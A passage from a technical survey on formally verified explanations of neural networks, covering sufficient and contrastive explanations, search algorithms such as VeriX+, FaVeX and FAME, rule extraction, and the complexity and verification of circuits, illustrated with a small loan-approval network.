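For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.6, a free feature can fall as low as 0.4. The bank refuses the applicant if the output is below 1/2.

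| Step | Order 1, 2, 3, 4: features free | Lowest output | Order 1, 3, 2, 4: features free | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4, so 1 stays free | 1 | 1.4, so 1 stays free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.0, so 2 stays free | 1, 3 | 0.8, so 3 stays free |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.4, so the program fixes 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.4, so the program fixes 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.4, so the program fixes 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.4, so the program fixes 4 |
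| Result | {3, 4} | | {2, 4} | |

Both answers are subset-minimal sufficient reasons within 0.6, but only {3, 4} also holds for larger changes. The other fails because the bank would refuse (0, 1, 0, 1), which keeps features 2 and 4 at 1.

For a contrastive explanation, the program works in reverse. It starts with every feature free and fixes each one that it can while still leaving a different decision possible. With the same applicant and ε, fixing feature 1 still allows a refusal, because the other three features can lower the output to 0.4. With feature 1 fixed, fixing any other feature makes a refusal impossible, so the contrastive explanation is {2, 3, 4}.

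The first "yes" comes with a witness, and any feature that the witness leaves unchanged can be fixed without a query.

### Searching in larger steps

Deletion needs one query per feature, even if only two features out of a thousand matter. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among constraints, can discard many features at once. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to sufficient reasons:

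1. Split the features into two halves. Fix the first half and let the second vary. If the class cannot change, the whole second half is unnecessary.
2. Otherwise, keep the first half fixed and apply the same method within the second half, to find which of its features are needed.
3. Fix those features and apply the method to the first half, to find what else is needed.

Suppose an applicant to the bank with ten pairs of features scores 1 on every feature, and the features in each pair are next to each other in the order. The program first checks that the decision can change at all. A second query shows that fixing features 1 to 10 guarantees approval, so the program drops features 11 to 20 together. Two more queries reduce the candidates to features 1 and 2, and another two show that neither is enough alone. This takes 6 queries in total, while deletion would take 20.

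QuickXplain loses its advantage over plain deletion if most features belong in the explanation. Nearly every attempt to discard a group then fails, and the program has to split the group down to single features. Huang and Marques-Silva used plain deletion in their experiments because, with only five features, QuickXplain would have made more queries.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a related method that finds contrastive explanations by binary search. The method orders the features and searches for the shortest prefix that can change the class when its features are free to vary. The last feature in that prefix must belong to the explanation, and all later features can be fixed. The method then repeats the search, keeping that last feature free permanently.

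For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) with no limit on distance, freeing features 1 and 2 is not enough to cause a refusal, but freeing 1, 2 and 3 is. Feature 3 therefore belongs to the explanation, and the program keeps feature 4 fixed. With feature 3 free, freeing only feature 1 as well is enough to cause a refusal, so the explanation is {1, 3}. If the largest explanation has k of the m features, this method takes on the order of k · log m queries.

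### Listing every explanation

One explanation may leave out a feature that appears in another, so an auditor who wants to know whether a protected feature ever matters for a decision needs more than one explanation. The minimal explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind, so a program can list both kinds together. Huang and Marques-Silva adapt MARCO, an algorithm for listing the contradictions in a set of constraints, as do Izza and Marques-Silva.

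In each round, a logic solver proposes which features to fix and which to leave free. The verifier then checks whether changing the free features can change the class.

- If they can, they contain a contrastive explanation. The program shrinks the set to a minimal one and records that later proposals must fix at least one of its features.
- If they cannot, the fixed features are a sufficient reason. The program shrinks that set and records that later proposals must free at least one of its features.

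The list is complete when no proposal satisfies all the recorded rules. Each round adds one new explanation, so the loan example takes six rounds, two for the sufficient reasons and four for the contrastive explanations.

A variation finds a smallest contrastive explanation without listing every explanation. The program keeps the sufficient reasons it has found so far and uses an optimiser to compute a smallest hitting set for them. If changing the features in that set can change the class, the set is a smallest contrastive explanation. If not, the remaining features contain a new sufficient reason. For the loan applicant, the program might find {3, 4} first and try {3}. Changing feature 3 alone cannot change the class, so the program finds {1, 2} among the remaining features. The smallest hitting sets of {1, 2} and {3, 4} have two features, and the first one it tries, say {1, 3}, works.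 Swapping the two kinds of explanation gives a method for finding a smallest sufficient reason, but it may first have to collect a huge number of contrastive explanations.

### When a query runs out of time

If the verifier cannot answer a query in time, the deletion program can assume that the class could change and fix the feature again. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the result is still a sufficient reason, because the program leaves a feature free only after the verifier proves that the class cannot change. However, the result may not be minimal.

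Suppose that, with no limit on distance, the program processes the loan applicant's features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It frees feature 1, but the next query, with 1 and 2 both free, runs out of time, so the program keeps feature 2 fixed. Freeing either 3 or 4 alongside 1 allows a refusal, so the result is {2, 3, 4}. Fixing these three features guarantees approval, but fixing only 3 and 4 would also guarantee it.

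The same reasoning applies to a sound verifier that is incomplete by design and returns "unknown" when its estimates are too rough. For contrastive explanations, the cautious choice after a timeout is instead to leave the feature free, because the last witness found still proves that the explanation is contrastive.

However, an explanation with unnecessary features can be nearly useless. For example, if every query times out, the program returns the entire input, which is always a sufficient reason. The size of an explanation therefore depends on the strength of the verifier as well as the behaviour of the network.

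### From 20 units to 300

The first formal explainers for neural networks translated the whole network into logical constraints and passed them to a general-purpose solver. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, this worked for networks with about 20 ReLU units. They replaced the general solver with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, and explained decisions within a distance ε.

The researchers ran their tests on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five possible outputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. They picked three random inputs per network and computed one explanation per input at ε = 0.05 and another at ε = 0.1, with inputs scaled to a common range. Every explanation took five queries, and each query could run for up to 80 minutes.

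In their tables, the median time per explanation is 27 seconds at ε = 0.05 and about 8 minutes at ε = 0.1. The slowest took almost five hours. At ε = 0.1, the explanations contain 1.8 of the five inputs on average, and 30 of the 135 are empty, which means the decision is robust within that distance. At least one query timed out for 29 explanations at ε = 0.1 and for 6 at ε = 0.05, so those may include inputs they do not need. (One input has an empty explanation at 0.1 but a two-feature explanation at 0.05, which is impossible, so the tables may contain a swapped row.)

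The networks are 15 times as large as the earlier ones, but the results are not directly comparable. The older methods proved that an explanation held for every possible input, while these explanations hold only near the original one. The gain in size came partly from Marabou and partly from this weaker guarantee. Having only five inputs also helped, because it meant only five queries were needed.

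### Images

Images have hundreds or thousands of features. VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, applies deletion to pixels, starting with those to which the network's output seems least sensitive. Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, tests batches of pixels by binary search, so one query can free a whole batch. Another version of VeriX+ is based on QuickXplain.

VeriX+ also changed the order in which the program tries the pixels. For each pixel, it lets only that pixel vary and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Pixels that barely lower the score go first, since they are most likely to be unnecessary.

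De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how the order of features affects the size of explanations. On a traffic-sign network with 100 hidden units, explanations averaged 852 features with the VeriX order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. Their own order, which uses the gap between the predicted class and the closest competing class, gave an average of 287. It also gave the smallest explanations on small networks for colour images, but the VeriX+ order gave smaller ones on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

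Even with a good order, computing exact explanations of image classifiers is practical only for small networks. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) ran VeriX+ with Marabou on a laptop-class processor. On an MNIST network with 20 hidden units, it took 14 seconds per explanation, and the average explanation had 280 pixels. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, it took 185 seconds, and the average explanation had 338 features. De Palma and colleagues put the practical limit for provably minimal explanations at between 20 and 60 ReLU units.

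Similar limits apply to contrastive explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva tested their binary search on MNIST and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, with a limit of four hours per explanation. The search timed out on 20% and 35% of the images for two fully connected MNIST networks, and on every image for the other three networks. They do not report how many units any of the five networks has.

Their faster program, SwiftCXp, spreads the queries over 30 processors and finished every test. Average times ranged from 18 seconds for a small traffic-sign network to 16 minutes for a convolutional MNIST network. For that network, the average explanation contained 572 of the 784 pixels.

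Part of SwiftCXp's speed comes from a check that can add up to 30 features to the explanation at once. Each processor fixes a different feature and leaves the other current candidates free. If the class can no longer change in any of these cases, all the fixed features are needed, and the program adds them to the explanation. This is safe because a feature that is needed while many others are free is still needed after the program fixes some of those others.

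Binary search was a weak baseline, though. For one MNIST network, it made 1,235 queries per explanation, when fixing pixels one at a time would have taken at most 784. Where binary search finished, its average time was close to SwiftCXp's (611 seconds against 588 for one network and 75 against 91 for the other), even though it used a single processor for its queries. The clear benefit of SwiftCXp's extra processors was that it could finish the difficult cases.

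Izza and Marques-Silva also listed 100 contrastive explanations for each image on two of the networks. This took about 4 minutes per image for traffic signs and 2 hours for digits. For one speed-limit sign, the explanations had 59 pixels on average, and all 100 together involved 160 pixels. Because the explanations overlapped heavily, the share of them that include a pixel can serve as that pixel's importance score.

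### Reusing work between similar queries

Consecutive queries in a deletion run are almost identical, since the second usually frees just one more feature than the first. A verifier that starts from scratch each time repeats much of its work. FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues, carries over two kinds of information from one query to the next.

The first thing FaVeX reuses between queries is the verifier's list of cases. The verifier uses branch and bound. It computes bounds on the network's output and, if these are inconclusive, picks a ReLU unit and treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. It keeps splitting until the bounds settle every case or time runs out. FaVeX saves the final list and starts the next query from it. The cases still cover every possibility after another feature becomes free, so the proof remains valid.

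FaVeX also saves the input that came closest to changing the class. In the next query, it holds the other features at that input's values and varies only the newly freed one. For the loan applicant with no limit on distance, a search with only feature 1 free ends at (0, 1, 1, 1), which the bank still approves. When feature 3 is also freed, FaVeX tries only new values of x₃ and soon reaches the refused applicant (0, 1, 0, 1). It can confirm any such change of class by running the network once. If the search fails, the verifier continues as usual.

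FaVeX begins with binary search but switches to testing one feature at a time once it finds a single feature that it cannot free. By then it has reached the part of the order where most features have to stay fixed, so testing them in batches wastes time.

The researchers compared FaVeX with the search procedures of VeriX and VeriX+, which they reimplemented on the same verifier. Each row in the table averages 100 images. The last dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

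| Hidden units | Dataset | One at a time, as in VeriX | Binary search, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s | 71 |
| 20 | GTSRB | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s | 352 |
| 100 | MNIST | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s | 83 |
| 100 | GTSRB | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s | 287 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s | 204 |

All the procedures find explanations of the same size. On GTSRB with 100 units, reusing cases reduced the average time from 477 seconds to 275. Narrowing the search for adversarial examples reduced it further to 55 seconds, and switching to single features reduced it to 30. These changes save time by avoiding repeated work, and they do not weaken the guarantee because every freed feature still has a proof.

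### Minimal relative to the verifier

Saving work is not enough for larger networks. De Palma and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units, which other researchers had trained to be easy to verify. With 60 seconds per query, a standard explanation of an MNIST digit took four hours on average and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no adversarial example in any query. Each of those pixels was included only because a query had timed out, so the explanation gave no evidence that any of them mattered.

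Their remedy is to change what counts as a good explanation. A verifier-optimal explanation sorts the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the class
- unknowns, for which the verifier ran out of time
- counterfactuals, for which it found an input with a different class.

Standard deletion fixes a feature when its verification query times out, but this version leaves the feature free in all later queries. Adversarial examples then become easier to find because more features can vary. The explanation consists of the unknowns, which are the features whose queries timed out, and the counterfactuals, which are the features whose queries returned an adversarial example.

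The table compares the two definitions, using FaVeX for both. The smaller network has about 25,000 ReLU units. Its results are averages over 10 images, and those for the larger network are averages over only 3.

| ReLU units | Dataset | Standard explanation | Verifier-optimal explanation | Of which counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | 248 features, 45 min | 255 features, 10 min | 160 |
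| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 461 features, 150 min | 462 features, 19 min | 210 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 452 features, 239 min | 457 features, 74 min | 207 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 731 features, 425 min | 733 features, 109 min | 467 |

The standard explanations contain no counterfactuals in any of the four rows. FaVeX also computed verifier-optimal explanations faster than the older search procedures, though by a smaller margin than on small networks. On the larger MNIST network it took 74 minutes, compared with 133 when testing one feature at a time and 153 with binary search. Reusing the verifier's cases no longer helped. De Palma and colleagues suggest that, with so many units, a split useful in one query is unlikely to be useful in the next.

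The new explanations are still sufficient reasons within ε, since the invariants are proved jointly, but they give a weaker guarantee about the features they include. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.6, if the query that frees features 1 and 2 times out, standard deletion fixes feature 2, finds that 1 and 3 can vary together, and ends with {2, 4}. The new method leaves feature 2 free, so the next query frees 1, 2 and 3 and finds a refusal. Feature 3 therefore becomes a counterfactual, and feature 4 follows in the same way. The result is {2, 3, 4}, even though feature 3 could have been freed if feature 2 had stayed fixed.

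This also contradicts the formal definition, which requires that the verifier fail to prove safety if any one feature from the explanation is added to the invariants. De Palma and colleagues state a theorem that FaVeX always meets this requirement, but their nine-feature illustration is a counterexample. Feature 8 ends up as a counterfactual there, although the verifier had proved in the standard run that it could vary along with the same five invariants. The theorem fails because the program never tests the feature with the unknowns fixed. The practical effect seems small, as the explanations in the experiments grew by less than 3%.

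A second weakness is that a feature labeled counterfactual may not have caused the class change. The verifier could miss an adversarial example in one query and find it in the next, after the program has freed another feature that is irrelevant to the example. The label means only that the class can change when all the listed features are free, not that the newest one is necessary.

### Bounding outputs and freeing many features at once

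FAME, the program by Boumazouza and colleagues, starts from a difference between adding features to an explanation and removing them. A program can add several features at once if each has its own adversarial example. But features that are unnecessary one at a time may matter together, so checking each one separately does not justify removing several at once. For the loan applicant with no limit on distance, either feature 1 or feature 3 can safely vary alone, but if both vary, the bank may refuse.

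Bounds do, if they show how much each feature could contribute to a change. FAME uses linear bounds, which replace every ReLU unit with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the loan network, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the output is never less than

(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₃ + x₄ − 1) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2

For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), this bound is 2, which is 1.5 above the threshold. Each free feature can lower it by at most ε. At ε = 0.6, two free features can lower it by at most 1.2, and three by as much as 1.8. One calculation therefore proves, without querying an exact verifier, that any two features can vary together.

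At ε = 1, features 1 and 2 can both vary, but the same bound allows only one free feature, since two could lower it by 2. The bound is too loose because it lets the first hidden unit's contribution fall to −1, although ReLU never outputs a negative number.

FAME reduces such errors by working in rounds. After freeing a batch, it computes new bounds assuming that at most m of the remaining features change, trying different values of m. This assumption narrows the range of possible inputs, which tightens the bounds. In the loan example, if only features 1 and 2 can vary, the second hidden unit stays at 1. The bound ReLU(z) ≥ 0 for the first unit then proves that the output is at least 1, so the program can free feature 2 as well.

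With several rival classes, each has its own budget, and a feature may use little of one budget and a lot of another. Choosing the largest possible batch of features is then NP-hard, so FAME repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any rival's budget is smallest. In a single round on four networks, this was roughly 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact optimiser, and the explanations had only 6 to 9 more features on average than the optimiser's.

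The bounds guarantee that the explanation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. FAME calls its result an abstract minimal explanation, meaning that these particular bounds cannot justify removing another feature. To obtain a minimal one, it can pass the remaining features to VeriX+ with an exact verifier. The table gives averages over 100 images per dataset, excluding those on which the decision was already robust, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

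| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

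On three of the four networks, FAME on its own found smaller explanations than VeriX+, even though VeriX+'s explanations were minimal and FAME's might not be. This can happen because a minimal explanation need not be a smallest one, and the two programs free features in different orders. The fully connected GTSRB network was the exception, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations".

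FAME was also tested on a residual network with five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, for which VeriX+ with Marabou either timed out or ran out of memory. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476, in 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The complete program freed only 241 on average, although its extra step should only free more pixels, and the paper does not explain the drop. Depending on which figure is right, an explanation contains about half or about three quarters of the image's pixels.

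### Protection against one chosen class

A verifier can also do less work if the user cares about a particular mistake. For example, reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than reading it as "no passing". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) describes ViTaX, a program in which the user names the class to guard against.

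ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they push the network towards the chosen class. A binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features can vary by up to ε while the original class still provably scores higher than the chosen one. In the paper's example with 16 features, the search tests the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 in turn and returns 5. For N features this takes about log₂ N queries, or roughly 10 for an MNIST image, compared with 784 for deletion. Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on images and on a regression task, and report more than 30% higher fidelity than existing methods, including VeriX.

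The result is a semifactual: even if these features change by up to ε, the network will not switch to the chosen class. Wang and colleagues sometimes state this more strongly, as a guarantee that the original classification persists. That doesn't follow, because the network could switch to a third class. For example, the bank with two interest rates gives the low one only when the output is at least 3/2. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), features 1 and 3 can each fall by 0.6 without risk of refusal, but the output can drop to 0.8, and the applicant would then lose the low rate.

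ViTaX saves queries by considering only sets made up of the highest-ranked features. If the sixth feature breaks the guarantee, the search stops, even if the seventh could have varied safely with the first five. The features it leaves fixed are enough to rule out the chosen class within ε, but they need not be a minimal set with that property. The verifier also compares the lowest possible score for the original class with the highest possible score for the chosen one. Those two extremes may occur at different inputs, so ViTaX can reject a set of features that is safe.

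### Whether people can use the explanations

The experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva, Izza and Marques-Silva, De Palma and colleagues, and Boumazouza and colleagues measure computation time and explanation size, but not whether an explanation helps anyone understand a network, predict its behaviour or notice a mistake. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that size is the only measure needed to compare formal explanations, because the verifier already guarantees that they are correct and a smaller one is "strictly better". That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the smaller explanation may still be too large to be useful.

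Huang and Marques-Silva cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Their aircraft explanations have at most five inputs, which is within that limit, but their image explanations have tens or hundreds of pixels. The pixel count may exaggerate how hard these are to understand, because people do not read pixels one by one and a group of pixels may form a recognisable shape.

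De Palma and colleagues offer some informal evidence of this. They judge the standard explanation for one MNIST digit too large to be meaningful, since it covers much of the image. The counterfactual pixels in the verifier-optimal explanation cover a small part of the image and, in the researchers' view, trace a change that would turn the digit into a different one. This is their own reading of a few selected images. A proper test would give people the explanations and check whether they could predict which changes to an image would alter the network's answer.

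## Checking explanations of a network's internal workings

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations show how a decision depends on the input, but not how the network computes it. Other explanations describe the network itself, for example by stating that it follows a certain rule on every input, or that it uses only a few of its hidden units for some task. Researchers usually find these explanations with heuristics, so the explanations can be false. Checking them is often a verification problem.

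### Rules extracted from networks

For about thirty years, researchers have written programs that turn a trained network into a list of if-then rules. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to check these rules. A rule holds if every input that meets its condition produces an output that meets its conclusion. Wurm considers four languages for rules. All the example rules in the table hold for the loan network.

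| Language | What the condition can contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Limits on single features, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | If x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.8, the bank approves |
| Oblique | Any linear inequalities, joined in the same way | If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, the bank approves |
| M-of-N | A count of how many conditions on a list are true | If at least three of the four features are 0.75 or more, the bank approves |
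| Monotonicity | A comparison between two inputs | If the bank approves x, and no feature is lower in y than in x, it approves y |

A rule can be checked with a verification query. The input constraint P is the rule's condition, the output constraint Q is the negation of its conclusion, and the rule holds exactly when the answer is "no". A monotonicity rule needs two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input y. The query is whether the first copy's output can be "approve" while the second's is "refuse".

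A proof that an M-of-N rule fails only has to list which conditions are true for one violating input and which units are active, even though "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" can be met by any of 184,756 different sets of ten. Once these are fixed, checking that such an input exists is a linear program. Wurm uses this argument to show that checking a rule in any of the four languages is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

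Checking can also be hard because of the rule rather than the network. Wurm's hardness proof for networks whose units output only 0 or 1 uses a rule whose condition is an arbitrary logical formula and whose conclusion is impossible. Such a rule holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever the network does.

The other two questions concern a set of rules without a particular network. The rules are consistent if some network satisfies all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for each input. Both properties are coNP-hard to check in the first three languages. One can show this by taking a formula and treating each feature above 1/2 as true and any other as false.

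- **Consistency:** One rule requires the output 0 everywhere, and another requires the output 1 wherever the formula is true. A network can obey both only if the formula is never true.
- **Exhaustiveness:** A single rule requires the output 0 wherever the formula is false. It fixes every output only if the formula is never true.

Both questions are trivial for monotonicity rules. Such rules are always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network with a constant output obeys all of them, whatever the constant is.

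If each rule has already been verified against the same network, the rules are known to be consistent, because that network obeys them all. Exhaustiveness is a more serious problem. Wurm proved that if a finite set of rules in the first three languages is both consistent and exhaustive, the only ReLU networks that obey it are constant. This is because a rule's conclusion can restrict the output to a range but cannot make it depend on the input. If a network's output varies within some small box of inputs where no rule's condition changes between true and false, rearranging the outputs inside that box gives a different network that obeys the same rules.

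This theorem is about numerical outputs, and rules can still determine every class. The bank approves an applicant if

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2, or x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3/2, or x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5/2

and refuses everyone else. These two oblique rules describe all its decisions, although they don't reveal whether an approved applicant's output was 1 or 2. Such a description can be far longer than the network, however. The bank with ten pairs of features has ten hidden units, but an oblique description of its decisions needs 1,023 inequalities, one for each way of choosing some of the pairs.

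### Rules about hidden units

A rule's condition can also refer to hidden units, as in "if h₁ is at least 1/2, the bank approves". *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a program that finds such rules, based on a method from 2019. The program runs the network on many inputs, records the values of the units in one layer, and fits a decision tree that predicts the outcome from those values. Each path in the tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a rule. The program then selects the rule that covers the most training inputs and checks it with the verifier Marabou, using one query for each rival class.

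The resulting proof covers fewer inputs than the rule does. In the queries, each pixel and each unit in the layer can vary only between the lowest and highest values found among the training images that satisfy the rule. If a query fails or times out, Prophecy narrows these ranges, if necessary down to a single image, for which the proof is bound to succeed.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network for handwritten digits. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 81% of the relevant training images. But the conditions in that rule concern the last layer, which has one unit per digit, so the rule comes close to restating how the network picks its answer. A rule for the digit 2, which used the 32 units in the layer before, covered only 16% of the relevant images. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the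 remaining three.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They used one of its internal layers, with 263,168 values per image, to predict whether CLIP would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They tested these rules on held-out images and did not attempt a proof. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, meaning that CLIP was right on 67% of the test images the rule covered. The published percentages imply that CLIP was also right on 67% of all the test images (100 of 149), so the rule did no better than picking images at random. The researchers nevertheless write that the rules "show potential".

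We can also use rules about hidden units to split a long proof in two. Suppose we want to prove that the bank approves everyone with x₁ and x₂ of at least 0.8. We first prove that h₁ is at least 0.6 for all such applicants, which involves only the first part of the network. We then prove that the bank approves whenever h₁ is at least 0.6, which involves only the rest. We can reuse the second proof for other groups of applicants. The method depends on finding an intermediate condition that holds for every applicant in the group and is strong enough to guarantee approval.

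### Circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Much of their work involves looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly carry out some behaviour on their own. To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network or replace its values with others, then check whether the behaviour survives.

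*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network gives the same output when all other neurons are set to 0. A local circuit must be sufficient for one or more given inputs, and a global circuit for every possible input. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient.

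If we count only the bank's decision as the output, {h₁} is a sufficient circuit for approving (1, 1, 1, 1), because h₁ alone gives an output of 1. {h₂} is also sufficient, by symmetry. Neither is sufficient globally, since with only h₁ the bank would refuse (0, 0, 1, 1). The only global sufficient circuit contains both units.

A sufficient circuit resembles a sufficient reason, with neurons in place of features, but the test holds the neurons outside the circuit at one fixed value instead of letting them take any value. For the refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0), even the empty circuit is sufficient, because the bank refuses everyone when both hidden units are set to 0.

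Unlike a sufficient reason, a sufficient circuit can also stop being sufficient when it grows. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units that all equal x. Its output is

h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃ = x

Suppose a circuit counts as faithful if its output always stays within 1/2 of the network's. Then {h₁} is faithful, because its output is x, but {h₁, h₃} is not, because its output is −x. Removing any single unit from the full network makes the output wrong by as much as 1 or 2, depending on the unit. A program that tries removing one unit at a time would therefore keep all three, although two are unnecessary.

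The same problem affects criteria that researchers use in practice. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* analyses the definitions from a well-known study of a language-model circuit. It shows that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, and that a circuit can meet the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them.

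### The complexity of finding circuits

Adolfi and colleagues classified the complexity of many questions about circuits in ordinary feedforward networks, some of which are listed in the table. Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems obtained by swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of Σ₂ᵖ problems. Patching means overwriting neurons with the values they take on another input.

| Problem | For given inputs | For every input |
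|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find at most k neurons that carry over another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find at most k neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
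| Check that removing any k neurons from a set H leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | Open |

The first row matches the results for short sufficient reasons, and the explanation is the same. Checking a circuit on one input takes one run, while checking a global circuit is a verification problem.

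Shallow networks don't remove the difficulty. The first four problems are W[1]-hard even when the parameter combines the number of layers, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit. (The same techniques show that finding a short sufficient reason is NP-hard for networks with only one hidden layer.)

Finding a circuit close to the smallest in size is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee getting arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Three kinds of algorithm that are randomised or only usually correct fail as well. These results leave open whether an algorithm could guarantee a circuit at most, say, ten times as large as the smallest.

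Some questions are easier. Finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another takes polynomial time, because one can run the network on every input in both sets and compare the neurons' responses. The robustness check in the fifth row is practical for given inputs if H is small. With 20 neurons in H, there are about a million subsets to try.

A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Suppose the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. If we remove the neurons one by one in any order, the output must become wrong at some step. The neurons present just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to it. Binary search finds such a step in about ten runs for a network with 1,000 neurons, but the circuit may contain hundreds of other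 neurons that do nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why circuits found by heuristics often disappoint. ACDC, a popular program, removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The gap between local and global problems could explain why some circuits match a network on test data but not on other inputs. These explanations are plausible, but worst-case results cannot establish why a heuristic failed on a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

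### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A circuit that agrees with the network on a sample of inputs may disagree on inputs very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check for this. They join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both read the same input, then check whether any input near the sampled ones makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If none does, the circuit is faithful to within δ throughout that region.

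A second guarantee concerns the values assigned to neurons outside the circuit. Setting them all to 0 is arbitrary, and the network may never produce that combination of values. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to work for all values that those neurons can take when the network's inputs come from a given region. The verification query gives the network and the circuit separate inputs and takes the replacement values from the network.

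This stricter test fixes the problem with the refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0). If h₂ can take any value between 0 and 1, {h₁} is no longer sufficient for the refusal, because h₂ = 1 would lead to approval, so the circuit needs both units. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), {h₁} is still sufficient and corresponds to the sufficient reason {1, 2}.

The researchers built circuits by removing components one at a time, and compared sampling with proof as ways to decide whether each removal was acceptable. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN on standard benchmark networks. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, which include TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft on the ground. The table shows averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

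| Dataset | Components, by sampling | Share robust, by sampling | Components, by proof | Time, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it found failed in the surrounding region. The proved circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger. The results for replacement values were similar. Of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values, 33% to 63% passed the stricter test, depending on the dataset. Finding each circuit that provably passed took 3 to 90 minutes.

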